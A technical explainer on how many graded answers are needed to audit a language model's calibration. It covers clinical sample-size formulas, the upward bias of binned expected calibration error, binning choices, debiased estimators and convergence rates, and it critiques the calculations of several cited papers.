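Medical researchers have worked on this problem longer, because doctors use models that predict a patient's risk of illness or death. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a hierarchy of calibration. Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall frequency of the outcome. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Moderate calibration requires the whole reliability curve to lie on the diagonal. Strong calibration, which according to the abstract's title occurs "only in utopia", requires predictions to be right for every combination of patient characteristics.

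If a language model were strongly calibrated, the answers it gave with 99% confidence would be right 99% of the time on every kind of question. The mean gap and Cox's line need few examples because they test only the two lowest levels of calibration.

### How clinical researchers choose a sample size

The traditional advice is to collect at least 100 events and 100 non-events, where an event is the outcome the model predicts. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed this in 2005, deriving it from the number needed to detect a chosen difference in performance with 80% power, according to *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021). In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large patient dataset.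 They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

Wrong answers are the scarce events in an audit of a language model. At an error rate of 2%, collecting 100 errors requires about 5,000 graded answers, and collecting 200 requires about 10,000.

Snell and colleagues found in simulations that even 200 events can leave estimates of calibration imprecise. Precision also depends on how widely the predictions vary, because a calibration slope is hard to estimate when nearly all of them are about the same.

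Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replace the fixed count with formulas. The auditor decides how narrow the confidence interval should be and solves for n. Their first formula concerns the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 when the mean gap is zero. If φ is the proportion of events and SE is the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm, then

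$$n = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi\,SE^2}$$

The second formula concerns Cox's slope. For a model that is calibrated, with L standing for the log odds of the stated confidence,

$$n = \frac{I_a}{SE^2\,(I_a I_b - I_{ab}^2)}$$

Here I_a is the average of p(1−p), I_ab is the average of L·p(1−p), and I_b is the average of L²·p(1−p). SE is now the target standard error of the slope. The term in brackets grows as the stated confidences spread out, which reduces n. If the model always states the same confidence, the term is zero and no sample is large enough to estimate the slope.

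Riley and colleagues applied both formulas to a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which has a frequency of 1.8%. Estimating the ratio roughly required 909 patients, and estimating the slope precisely required 9,835.

### A model with a 2% error rate

Suppose a calibrated language model assigns 99% confidence to eight of every nine answers and 90% to the ninth, which gives an error rate of 2%. A second model has the same error rate but assigns 99% confidence to three quarters of its answers and 95% to the rest. The ratio formula gives the same sample size for both models, but the slope formula doesn't.

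| What the auditor estimates | 95% interval if the model is calibrated | Graded answers | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed / expected errors | 0.62 to 1.62 | 817 | 16 |
| Observed / expected errors | 0.80 to 1.25 | 3,780 | 76 |
| Slope, confidences of 99% and 90% | 0.85 to 1.15 | 6,350 | 127 |
| Slope, confidences of 99% and 90% | 0.9 to 1.1 | 14,300 | 286 |
| Slope, confidences of 99% and 95% | 0.9 to 1.1 | 30,900 | 618 |

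The ratio must count errors rather than right answers. If right answers are the events, φ is 0.98 and, by the formula, only eight answers are needed to estimate the ratio to within about 10%. That margin is too wide to be useful, because 10% of the right answers is nearly five times the number of errors.

The slope targets are very strict at this error rate. If the first model's slope were 0.9 and its overall accuracy were still 98%, it would be right on 98.9% of the answers marked 99% and 91% of those marked 90%. Few auditors need to detect such small gaps. The 5,000 answers needed under the 100-error rule would give an interval of about 0.83 to 1.17 for the first model, which is adequate for most purposes. For the model with the narrower range of confidences, the interval would be 0.75 to 1.25.

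Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that the distribution of predictions is perhaps the hardest input to guess in medicine. An auditor of a language model can find it by running the model on the questions before grading any answers, but the error rate is still unknown then. For such inputs, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* using a range of plausible values and choosing a sample that has, say, a 90% chance of producing an interval as narrow as the target.

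### Power or precision?

Riley and colleagues advise against choosing a sample size by its power to detect miscalibration, because the resulting estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. Pavlou and colleagues also prefer to aim for precision in most studies, but consider power appropriate for checking whether a model's performance holds up in a new population.

For the mean gap, the two approaches give similar sample sizes. The 860 answers that give 80% power to detect two points of overconfidence also give an interval of about 1.5 points on either side of the estimate when the model is calibrated, so an auditor who observes a gap of zero can rule out two points of average overconfidence. An audit meant to support a claim of good calibration should therefore set a target for the interval's width.

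A precise estimate of the slope still leaves the curve uncertain. In their 2024 paper, Riley and colleagues calculated that 949 patients would be enough to estimate the slope of a COVID-19 risk model to within 0.15. They then simulated 100 studies of that size in which the model was perfectly calibrated. At most predicted risks, the 100 estimated curves were spread over 5 to 15 percentage points. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients only reduced the spread to between 5 and 10 points.

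## Why does binned calibration error come out above zero for a perfectly calibrated model?

Papers on language models usually report calibration as a single number, the binned expected calibration error (ECE). This number is almost always positive, even for a perfectly calibrated model, where it should be zero. With a few hundred graded answers, it can be several percentage points.

### How the calculation works

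1. Sort the answers into B bins by stated confidence.
2. In each bin, calculate the average stated confidence and the accuracy.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose 70% of the answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 94%, and the other 30% fall in a bin with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 87%. The binned ECE is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7 percentage points.

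There are two common ways to draw the bins. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, so ten of them run from 0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on. Equal-count bins (also called equal-mass or adaptive bins) each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrow where many answers have similar confidences and wide where few do.

### Noise adds up when signs disappear

A perfectly calibrated model makes five errors on average in 100 answers marked 95% confident, but it makes exactly five in only 18% of batches. With three errors, accuracy is 2 points above confidence, and with seven it is 2 points below. These gaps tend to cancel across bins in the mean calibration gap, but binned ECE uses their absolute values, so they add up to a result above zero.

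The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. With n answers in B equal-count bins, each bin has n/B answers, and its observed gap has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)B/n). The average size of a normally distributed deviation, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. If all the stated confidences are close to p, every bin has the same expected gap, and so does their average:

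$$E[\text{binned ECE}] \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

The table gives exact binomial values for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Graded answers | Bins | Expected binned ECE, confidences near 95% | Confidences near 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many answers or a quarter as many bins. When a model states 99% confidence, an auditor might well be looking for a one-point gap between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 answers in ten bins, the expected binned ECE is 1.3 points for a model with that gap and 0.7 points for a calibrated one. The models' true errors differ by one point, but their expected scores differ by only about 0.6 points, and the scores vary enough between audits to overlap.

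Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the bias for image classifiers. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence distribution of a real classifier, then ran a million audits of 200 answers with 15 equal-width bins. The measured calibration errors were systematically large. In other simulations, the result for a calibrated model could still be two points too high with 5,000 answers. The paper measures error as the square root of the average squared gap, which is never smaller than the average absolute gap, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

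Roelofs and colleagues also tested how well these scores detect miscalibration when the false alarm rate is held at 5%. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% could be detected. Those simulations spread confidences evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance of outcomes across that range is on average 17 times the variance at 99% confidence, so an audit of mostly high confidences needs fewer answers to detect the same gap in percentage points.

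### A test on a language model

Noise adds less to the score when the true gaps are large, because it then rarely reverses the sign of a gap. If a bin's true gap is twice the standard deviation of its noise, the measured absolute gap is on average only about 1% too high.

An experiment by Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) in *The Confidence Trap* illustrates this. They measured how confidently language models choose between male and female pronouns, and counted a choice as right if it matched human annotators' judgment. They used the 771 suitable sentences from WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. For each of five sample sizes, they drew 100 random subsets and calculated the binned ECE of one model, DeepSeek-8B, on each.

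| Sentences drawn | Mean binned ECE | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.3% | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 25.2% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 24.3% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 24.2% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 24.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The mean falls by 2.3 points between 50 and 500 sentences, which is a small bias for such small samples. A calibrated model that gave 50 answers, all with confidence near 75%, would have an expected binned ECE of about 16 points with ten equal-count bins. The bias is small here because DeepSeek-8B is so badly calibrated on this task that noise makes little difference.

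The published standard deviations are too small for the larger samples. Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement, so a subset of 500 contains 65% of all the sentences, and any two overlap heavily. A subset of all 771 would always give the same result, although results would vary across fresh sets of 771 sentences. The last column applies the usual correction for drawing from a finite pool, which is approximate here because it was designed for averages. The corrected spread falls by a factor of 3.1 between 50 and 500 sentences, close to the 3.2 expected from independent samples, while the uncorrected spread falls by a factor of 5. Because the pool is finite, the means also approach the binned ECE of its 771 sentences, which noise slightly inflates.

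### Gaps that a bin hides

Binning can also make the measured error too low. If a bin contains overconfident answers at one stated confidence and underconfident ones at another, the gaps cancel before the calculation takes the absolute value.

With ten equal-width bins, all confidences between 90% and 100% fall in the same bin. Suppose a model gives half its answers 91% confidence and the other half 99%, and gets 95% of each half right. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so with unlimited data the binned ECE is zero. But the true calibration error is four points, and the answers given 99% confidence contain five times as many errors as they should. This is a serious flaw in an audit of high confidences, because a single bin covers expected error rates from 10% down to zero.

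Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can hide part of the true error but never increase it. For any set of bins and a model with continuous confidences, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49 points. In an experiment with an image classifier and 25,000 test images, the measured error was about 2% with 15 bins and higher with more bins. They concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure.

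But adding bins also increases noise, which can raise the score even when there are no hidden gaps. With 25,000 images, noise contributes less to the rise than it would in a typical language model audit.

Both biases appear in *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports binned ECE for LLaMA-3 on 1,000 four-option questions in each of 15 languages, using token probabilities and equal-width bins. The last column below is a rough estimate of the binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the English questions. It assumes that the answers are spread evenly over the bins possible for a four-option question, and it takes the typical p(1−p) from LLaMA-3's Brier score.

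| Bins | English | Average of other languages | Calibrated model, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 17.9% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 23.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| 25 | 6.1% | 23.1% | 4.6% |

The English score nearly doubles between 5 and 25 bins, rising 2.9 points, of which noise alone would add about 2.5. In the other languages, the score rises five points between 5 and 10 bins and then stays flat. Noise can't explain that rise, because it adds little to gaps averaging 23 points, so gaps in opposite directions must have cancelled out within the five wide bins. The conclusion that LLaMA-3 is much better calibrated in English holds for every number of bins, but the English score is less informative because a large part of it could be noise.

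### When the number of bins changes the verdict

Large differences between methods usually remain when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the original confidences of a model called Laya with two corrected versions on 1,065 items, and reports the same ranking for all five ways of binning. The better correction reduces the error by 51% with 5 bins (from 13.3% to 6.5%) but by only 42% with 20 bins (from 15.6% to 9.0%). Noise inflates the error of the better-calibrated version proportionally more, so extra bins make the correction look less effective.

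Small differences in binned ECE are less robust. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbal confidence with a probe, a small model that estimates confidence from a language model's internal activity. On 842 questions, their binned ECEs are nearly equal with 10 bins, at 3.3% and 3.4%. With 15 bins, verbal confidence appears clearly better, at 3.7% against 5.0%. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated signal with the probe's Brier score could have an expected binned ECE of up to 3.4% with 10 bins and 4.2% with 15, so neither comparison is good evidence about which source is better calibrated.

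Some papers set the number of bins by a rule. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins and the Sturges rule, which rounds log₂ n + 1 up to a whole number. For 1,000 answers, this gives 11 bins of about 91 each. The paper's justification is that every bin has a statistically meaningful number of answers, but how many answers are enough depends on their confidence. If the model is calibrated, a bin of 91 answers with 99% confidence contains fewer than one error on average.

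*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites another suggestion, which is to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers. The paper shows that the noise bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. The cube-root rule meets this condition, but because the number of bins grows with the sample, halving the noise bias takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many when the number of bins is fixed.

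### Equal-width or equal-count bins?

Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-count bins, which had less bias than equal-width bins in all their simulations of realistic image classifiers. Part of the reason is that their measure averages squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Noise adds p(1−p)/n to that average for every occupied bin, where n is the total number of answers, however few of them the bin contains. An almost empty bin near 50% therefore adds about as much noise as 25 bins near 99%. Equal-width binning leaves several of these sparse bins in the middle of the scale, while equal-count bins mostly cover the top, where most answers fall.

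The advantage doesn't carry over fully to ordinary binned ECE, which averages absolute gaps and gives sparse bins little weight. If a calibrated model's 1,000 answers all have confidences near 99%, ten equal-width bins put them all in one bin, and noise contributes about 0.25 points. Ten equal-count bins put 100 in each, and noise contributes 0.7 points. Equal-count bins are still useful here, despite the added noise, because they can separate confidences of 98.5% from 99.5%.

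Verbal confidences add a further difficulty because many answers share exactly the same value. Dai and Wang point out that this leaves most equal-width bins sparse or empty. Equal-count bins can split identical confidences across several bins. If 42% of answers are marked 95%, ten equal-count bins must divide those answers among at least five bins. Splitting them adds noise and can't reveal a hidden gap, since there is only one stated confidence to check. The result may also depend on the order in which the software lists tied answers.

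The choice of bins can change how models compare. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) calculated binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins and again with 15 equal-count bins. Switching to equal-count bins raised the median score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which stated its confidence verbally, from 7.3% to 12.3%, and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 7.5% to 15.6%. The score of Jev, a model with nearly continuous confidences, barely changed, from 15.7% to 15.4%. Sonnet 5 went from half of Jev's error to roughly the same error. The paper concludes that part of the Claude models' apparent advantage arose because their confidences were concentrated on a few round numbers. That may be right, since opposite gaps at 95% and 100% can cancel within a wide bin. But splitting tied values across bins would also raise the scores, so the increase isn't necessarily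 real miscalibration.

The simplest solution for verbal confidence is to give each common value its own bin and pool only the rare ones. This avoids both problems for the values that make up most of the answers. It also avoids arbitrary choices, such as whether to group answers marked 90% with those marked 85% or 95%.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotone-sweep estimator, which sets the number of bins automatically. They assume that a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises. The estimator starts with two bins holding equal numbers of examples, then tries three, four and so on. It stops when a bin has lower accuracy than the one below it in confidence, and uses the previous number of bins. Such a drop suggests that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate.

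In simulations based on ten image classifiers, the sweep had less bias than ordinary binned ECE. The researchers also used each estimator to pick the best of three recalibration methods. The sweep led to the same pick as their best estimate of the true error for seven of the ten classifiers, and binned ECE did so for three. The sweep works less well when the model is perfectly calibrated, because the best number of bins is then four or fewer and the sweep tends to use more.

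In a recent study of language models, Moore and colleagues use the sweep for all their calibration measurements. They tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on question sets ranging from 421 to more than 14,000 questions. The method suits their token-based confidences better than verbal ones, where ties are again a problem. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer than comparing results across question sets, because the remaining noise depends on the number of questions.

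The assumption that accuracy rises with confidence is hard to check in an audit of high confidences. If nearly all answers have a confidence of about 99%, the bins have almost equal accuracy, and chance mostly determines the order of their measured accuracies. For a calibrated model, the sweep would then usually stop at one or two bins. Using so few bins keeps noise low but allows overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin to cancel.

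### Subtracting the noise

Instead of limiting the noise, an auditor can estimate it and subtract it. This is straightforward for squared gaps. Suppose a bin has m answers, a stated confidence of s and a true accuracy of a. The observed accuracy, â, varies around a with a variance of a(1−a)/m. The expected squared gap is therefore

$$E\big[(s-\hat a)^2\big] = (s-a)^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{m}$$

The first term is the squared gap the auditor wants, and the second is noise. The auditor doesn't know a, but can estimate the noise from â. The average value of â(1−â) is slightly too low, at a(1−a)(m−1)/m, because the observed accuracy also varies. Dividing by m−1 instead of m corrects for this exactly. The debiased squared error subtracts the result from each bin:

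$$\text{debiased squared error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(s_b-\hat a_b)^2 - \frac{\hat a_b(1-\hat a_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Meteorologists introduced this estimator to remove the same bias from a decomposition of the Brier score. For a calibrated model with 1,000 answers near 95% confidence in ten bins, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.000475, or a gap of 2.2 percentage points, while the corrected squared error averages zero.

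The correction would remove most of the probe's apparent error on the 842 questions in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The paper reports a squared calibration error of 0.0022 with ten bins. If all ten bins contain answers, noise contributes about 0.0020 of that.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of answers an audit needs. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected version needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, B, while the debiased version needs one roughly proportional to √B. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the sample size by about 100 for the uncorrected version and about 10 for the debiased one. Uncorrected noise is positive in every bin, so it grows in proportion to the number of bins. After the subtraction, each bin's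 remaining error is as likely to lower the total as to raise it, so these errors largely cancel.

The proof requires every bin to have at least half of an equal share of the answers. Equal-count bins meet this condition, but equal-width bins usually don't when most confidences are high. Kumar and colleagues repeatedly resampled an image classifier's test set of 7,000 images and compared each estimate with the error on the full set. The debiased estimates were closer, especially with 100 bins or small samples.

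The correction is right on average, but a single result can be far off. A bin of 100 answers marked 99% contributes a squared gap of +0.0001 if it contains no errors and −0.0001 if it contains one. The total can be negative, and then the auditor can't take its square root to express the error in percentage points. The correction also does nothing about gaps that cancel within a bin, so the answers marked 91% and 99% in the earlier example would still look perfectly calibrated.

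Ordinary binned ECE has no equally simple correction, because the amount that noise adds to an absolute gap depends on the unknown true gap. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating that amount by simulation. For each bin, the auditor draws many values from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, calculates how much the average absolute gap increases, and subtracts the increase from the binned ECE. They call this a heuristic and offer no proof, though it improved estimates for image classifiers.

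For a calibrated model, the simulation-based correction removes only about 40% of the bias. The simulation starts from observed gaps that already contain noise, and adding noise to a nonzero gap increases its average size by less than it would increase a gap of zero. In the example with 1,000 answers near 95%, the correction lowers the expected score from 1.7 points to 1.0. It doesn't change the gap in a bin with no errors, because that bin's estimated variance is zero.

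*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), which describes software for monitoring AI models, recommends reporting debiased ECE. In its test on synthetic data, the correction lowered an error of 43% by about half a percentage point, which makes little difference to an error that large. The correction matters most when a model's binned ECE is only a few percentage points. In that case, the auditor should also report the number of answers, the number and type of bins, and the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same number of answers and the same bins.

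## How fast does the required sample grow when the whole reliability curve must be measured?

When an auditor checks one stated confidence, or one average over all answers, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many graded answers. The same holds for a model that states only a handful of values, because the auditor can check each one separately. With continuous confidences, such as token probabilities, the required sample can grow faster because the reliability curve can leave the diagonal anywhere, in either direction, and cross back soon after. Detecting an error half as large can then take 5.7 times as many answers, and halving the margin of error on the true calibration error can take eight times as many.

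Let d be the size of the gap or error, as a fraction, and e the error rate. The table shows how the required sample grows for each of the three tasks when e is 1%. We assume that the calibration gap changes by at most one point when the stated confidence changes by one point, and we set all unknown constants to 1.

| d | Detect a gap at one stated confidence (e/d²) | Detect an error anywhere on a smooth curve (e/d^2.5) | Estimate the true calibration error (e/d³) |
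|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 points | 400 | 5,700 | 80,000 |
| 0.25 points | 1,600 | 32,000 | 640,000 |

The table shows how fast the required sample grows, but its absolute numbers are too low for planning. For example, detecting half a percentage point of overconfidence at a stated confidence of 99% with 80% power takes about 3,000 answers. The table lists 400 because e/d² omits the factor that sets the power and the risk of a false alarm.

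### Detecting an error anywhere on the curve

T-Cal, Lee and colleagues' test, uses a debiased squared error similar to the one in the previous section. It averages zero for a calibrated model. If n answers are split equally among B bins, its standard deviation from chance is about e√(2B)/n. A calibration error of d adds about d² to the average. Ignoring constants, the auditor therefore needs about e√B/d² answers to distinguish the error from chance.

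The bins also have to be narrow enough that opposite gaps don't cancel inside them. Let L be the steepness of the gap, meaning the most it can change, in points, per point of stated confidence. (Mathematicians call a curve with such a limit Lipschitz.) Within a bin of width 1/B, the gap changes by at most L/B, and cancelling does little harm once this is below about d. So the auditor needs about L/d bins, and the number of answers becomes

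$$n \approx \frac{e\sqrt{B}}{d^2} = \frac{e\sqrt{L}}{d^{2.5}}$$

An error of half a point requires 200 bins and about 5,700 answers. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on the 1/d^2.5 growth if the auditor knows only that the curve's steepness is limited. They define d as the root-mean-square calibration error, which is never smaller than the true calibration error, so the rate also covers every model whose true calibration error is at least d.

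Smoother curves require fewer examples to test. If the slope of the gap also changes gradually, the growth falls to 1/d^2.25, and with further smoothness it approaches 1/d². If the gap can change as fast as the square root of the distance between two confidences, the growth rises to 1/d³. These rates apply to the confidence in the model's chosen answer. Testing the probabilities of all four options of a multiple-choice question jointly raises the growth to 1/d^3.5, because the bins then have to cover a three-dimensional space.

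An auditor rarely knows how smooth the curve is, so T-Cal repeats the calculation with several numbers of bins. It compares each result with what would be expected from a perfectly calibrated model and reports miscalibration if any result is too large. Repeating the calculation raises the smallest detectable error only by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the sample size.

### Estimating the average gap

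To estimate the true calibration error, the auditor has to measure small gaps as well as large ones. Wang derives the growth rate from the two errors in binned ECE. Gaps that cancel inside bins can lower the result by up to L/B. Noise can raise it by up to about √(eB/n), since each bin has n/B answers. Together,

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{eB}{n}}$$

Adding bins reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal when B = (L²n/e)^(1/3), and each is then (Le/n)^(1/3). Setting this equal to d gives

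$$n = \frac{Le}{d^3}$$

With an error rate of 1%, a steepness of 1 and a target of half a point, the auditor needs 200 bins of 400 answers each, or 80,000 in total. In the worst case, the two errors can still add up to a full point, and bringing their sum down to half a point takes eight times as many answers, or 640,000.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, derive the same growth with a different method. They compute an upper limit on the true calibration error that holds with a chosen probability at any sample size. For curves with limited steepness, the gap between this limit and the true error shrinks in theory as n^(−1/3). On synthetic data, the gap for their binned version shrank with measured exponents between −0.35 and −0.57, at least as fast as the theory predicts.

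Certifying the error to within one or two points still took them about ten million samples, in large part because they allow the reliability curve to be steep. To guarantee a smooth curve without assuming one, they shift each confidence at random by an amount on the scale of 1.6 points, which limits the curve's slope to 32. With L = 32 and the largest possible variance, 0.25, in place of e, the formula gives a sample size of eight million answers for a one-point error. The shift hardly affected how well their classifiers separated right from wrong, but in an audit of high confidences it would blur the difference between 97% and 99%, whose expected error rates differ by a factor of three.

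### Can another method need fewer answers?

The derivation shows how many answers binning needs. Wang also claims that no estimator can do better, which would mean that the task requires that many answers whatever the method. The main proof adapts a 1999 result by Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny on estimating the average absolute height of a curve from noisy data. It establishes the n^(−1/3) rate only up to a logarithmic factor.

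A supposedly simpler proof in the appendix doesn't work. It uses curves whose gap is either +h or −h in each bin and shows that an auditor can't reliably tell them apart. But all these curves have a calibration error of exactly h, so an estimator that always returned h would be right. The curves also jump between bins, which violates the limit on steepness.

Wang's conjecture that the rate is exactly (Le/n)^(1/3), with no logarithmic factor, is probably false. Han, Jiao and Mukherjee (2019), in *On Estimation of L_r-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models*, studied a simplified problem in which the analyst sees a curve through continuous random noise. For curves of this smoothness, they constructed an estimator whose error shrinks as (n log n)^(−1/3), slightly faster than n^(−1/3). One of Wang's proofs treats a calibration audit as equivalent to this problem, so the faster rate probably applies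 to audits too.

The absolute value has a corner at zero, which causes the noise bias in binned ECE. To address this, the faster estimator replaces the absolute value with a polynomial for small gaps, because an analyst can estimate powers of a gap without bias. The debiased squared error uses the same fact for the second power.

The improvement is of little use for an audit. The theorem of Han and colleagues describes what happens as n grows without limit, and n = 80,000 is far too small for that result to apply. At that size, the theorem's conditions would make the estimator treat every gap within about 27 standard errors of zero as small, and approximate the absolute value there with a polynomial of degree about 2.

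### When does the worst case apply?

The 1/d³ growth comes from curves that stay close to the diagonal and keep crossing it. Near a crossing, noise often reverses the sign of a measured gap, which inflates the average gap size. Gaps much larger than the noise keep their signs, and Han and colleagues note that the problem is much easier for curves that stay away from the diagonal.

Simulations support this. When Wang simulated wave-shaped gaps, the error of binned ECE approached the slow n^(−1/3) rate only as the number of crossings grew. Ciosek and colleagues compared binned ECE with their certified limits on four synthetic curves. Binned ECE did extremely well on three, but on the fourth its error was large and didn't fall as the sample grew. An auditor can't tell from binned ECE alone which kind of curve the model has.

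The language models in Wang's study are far from the worst case. Llama-3.1-405B had a binned ECE of 11.8% on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. Its average confidence was about 12 points above its accuracy, so nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy must have had the same sign. Wang's bootstrap interval for the ECE runs from 11.3% to 12.4%, about half a point on either side. The worst-case formula gives an error of 2.5 points for the same data, nearly five times as much.

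The formula is also too pessimistic for very accurate models, because it lets the confidences fill the whole scale from 0 to 100%. A calibrated model with an error rate of 1% has an average confidence of 99%, so nearly all its answers must lie within a few points of 100%. If the confidences cover a range of width w, each bin has a width of w/B instead of 1/B, and the requirement becomes

$$n = \frac{Lwe}{d^3}$$

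If the confidences are spread evenly between 98% and 100%, w is 0.02 and the auditor needs 1,600 answers in four bins instead of 80,000 in 200. With a steepness of 1, the gap can change by at most two percentage points over the whole range, so it can't zigzag much.

This saving depends on the curve's steepness, L, which is hard to measure near 100%. Wang estimates L from 20 equal-width bins, the last of which covers 95% to 100%. On MMLU, the three models tested gave 77% to 92% of their answers with more than 99% confidence, so the estimate misses the part of the curve where most answers lie. The estimate is also unstable. For Qwen3-Next-80B on the same questions, one of Wang's tables gives L as 2.45 and another gives 5, the highest value the method allows. Still, L would have to be about 50 to raise the requirement in the example back to 80,000, and that would require very sharp local bends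 in the curve.

### The threshold at one expected error

Wang describes a sharp threshold where n × e is about 1, the point at which the auditor should expect to see one error. Below that threshold, no method can reliably detect that a model makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies. This agrees with the binomial calculations for a single stated confidence.

But the power to detect overconfidence rises gradually with sample size. For a model that states 99% confidence and is right 98% of the time, an exact test has 14% power with 100 answers, where n × e = 1, so an auditor who plans for that sample will usually miss the overconfidence. Power rises to 39% with 300 answers and reaches 80% only at 905, where n × e is about 9.

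Wang also asks how the sample must grow if d stays proportional to e, so that a more accurate model has to meet a stricter standard. The paper gives the required sample as 1/e² in its introduction and 1/e in a later theorem because the two figures are for different tasks. With d = e, estimating the true calibration error takes L/e² answers, while detecting a gap at one stated confidence takes 1/e. For an error rate of 1%, these come to 10,000 and 100 answers, again with constants set to 1.

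The higher figure applies only when the model's confidences fill the whole scale. If their range narrows in proportion to the error rate, as it does for a calibrated model, w is about 2e and the number of answers needed for estimation falls to about 2L/e. Better models still need more answers by this standard, but halving the error rate then doubles the number instead of quadrupling it.

### Benchmark floors

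Wang calculates a "verification floor" for common question sets from the formula (Le/n)^(1/3), setting L and the unknown constant to 1, and recommends treating any difference below the floor as a tie. For the same error rates, the last column below gives the smallest uniform overconfidence that a simple test of the mean gap would detect with 80% power.

| Question set | Questions | Error rate assumed | Wang's floor | Detectable uniform gap |
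|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 15% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 40% | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 13.6 | 8.8 |

Small question sets can't support fine comparisons of calibration. With 198 questions, even a uniform gap of eight points is easy to miss. But the floors are not hard limits, because the true constant could be above or below 1 and a uniform gap is much easier to detect than the worst-case curve. The floors also depend on the model's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the floor on GPQA Diamond would be 6.3 points.

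Wang also wrongly applies the floors to differences in accuracy. On the 1,534 MMLU questions about professional law, three models scored 72%, 68% and 68%. Wang compares the four-point difference with a calibration floor of 17.5 points and calls it noise. But the standard error of a difference between two such accuracies is about 1.7 points, so this difference is 2.4 standard errors. It would be significant in an ordinary test, although less convincingly after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 17.5-point floor is also larger than the formula gives, since even the highest steepness the paper allows produces a floor of about 10 points.

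The claim that 65% of the per-subject rankings on MMLU are noise comes from this comparison, so it is unreliable. Elsewhere, Wang uses the correct standard for accuracy and calculates a floor of 0.6 points on the full MMLU set, compared with 2.8 points for calibration.

Audits of subgroups need more questions because each group supplies only part of a random sample. If a group makes up 5% of the sample, the auditor must ask an average of 20 questions for every answer needed from that group. Wang considers ten groups, the smallest with a 5% share, and a target of two points at an error rate of 5%. The formula requires 6,250 answers per group, so a random sample of 125,000 would be enough for the smallest group and more than enough for the others. The paper multiplies this by ten to get 1.25 million, as if each group needed its own sample. It then concludes that the roughly 700,000 labels available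 in medical imaging are too few, although they far exceed the 125,000 that its formula requires.

The estimates for systems that chain several models are similarly inflated. Wang multiplies the steepness of each step, so auditing a chain of ten steps, each with a steepness of 2, takes 1,024 times as many examples as auditing a single model. This product is close to the maximum possible combined steepness, and real systems may be far below it. An auditor can measure the steepness of the final output directly. In the paper's one real example, a chain of two models had an estimated steepness of 3.05, compared with 1.41 for the first model alone, which would roughly double the number of examples needed.

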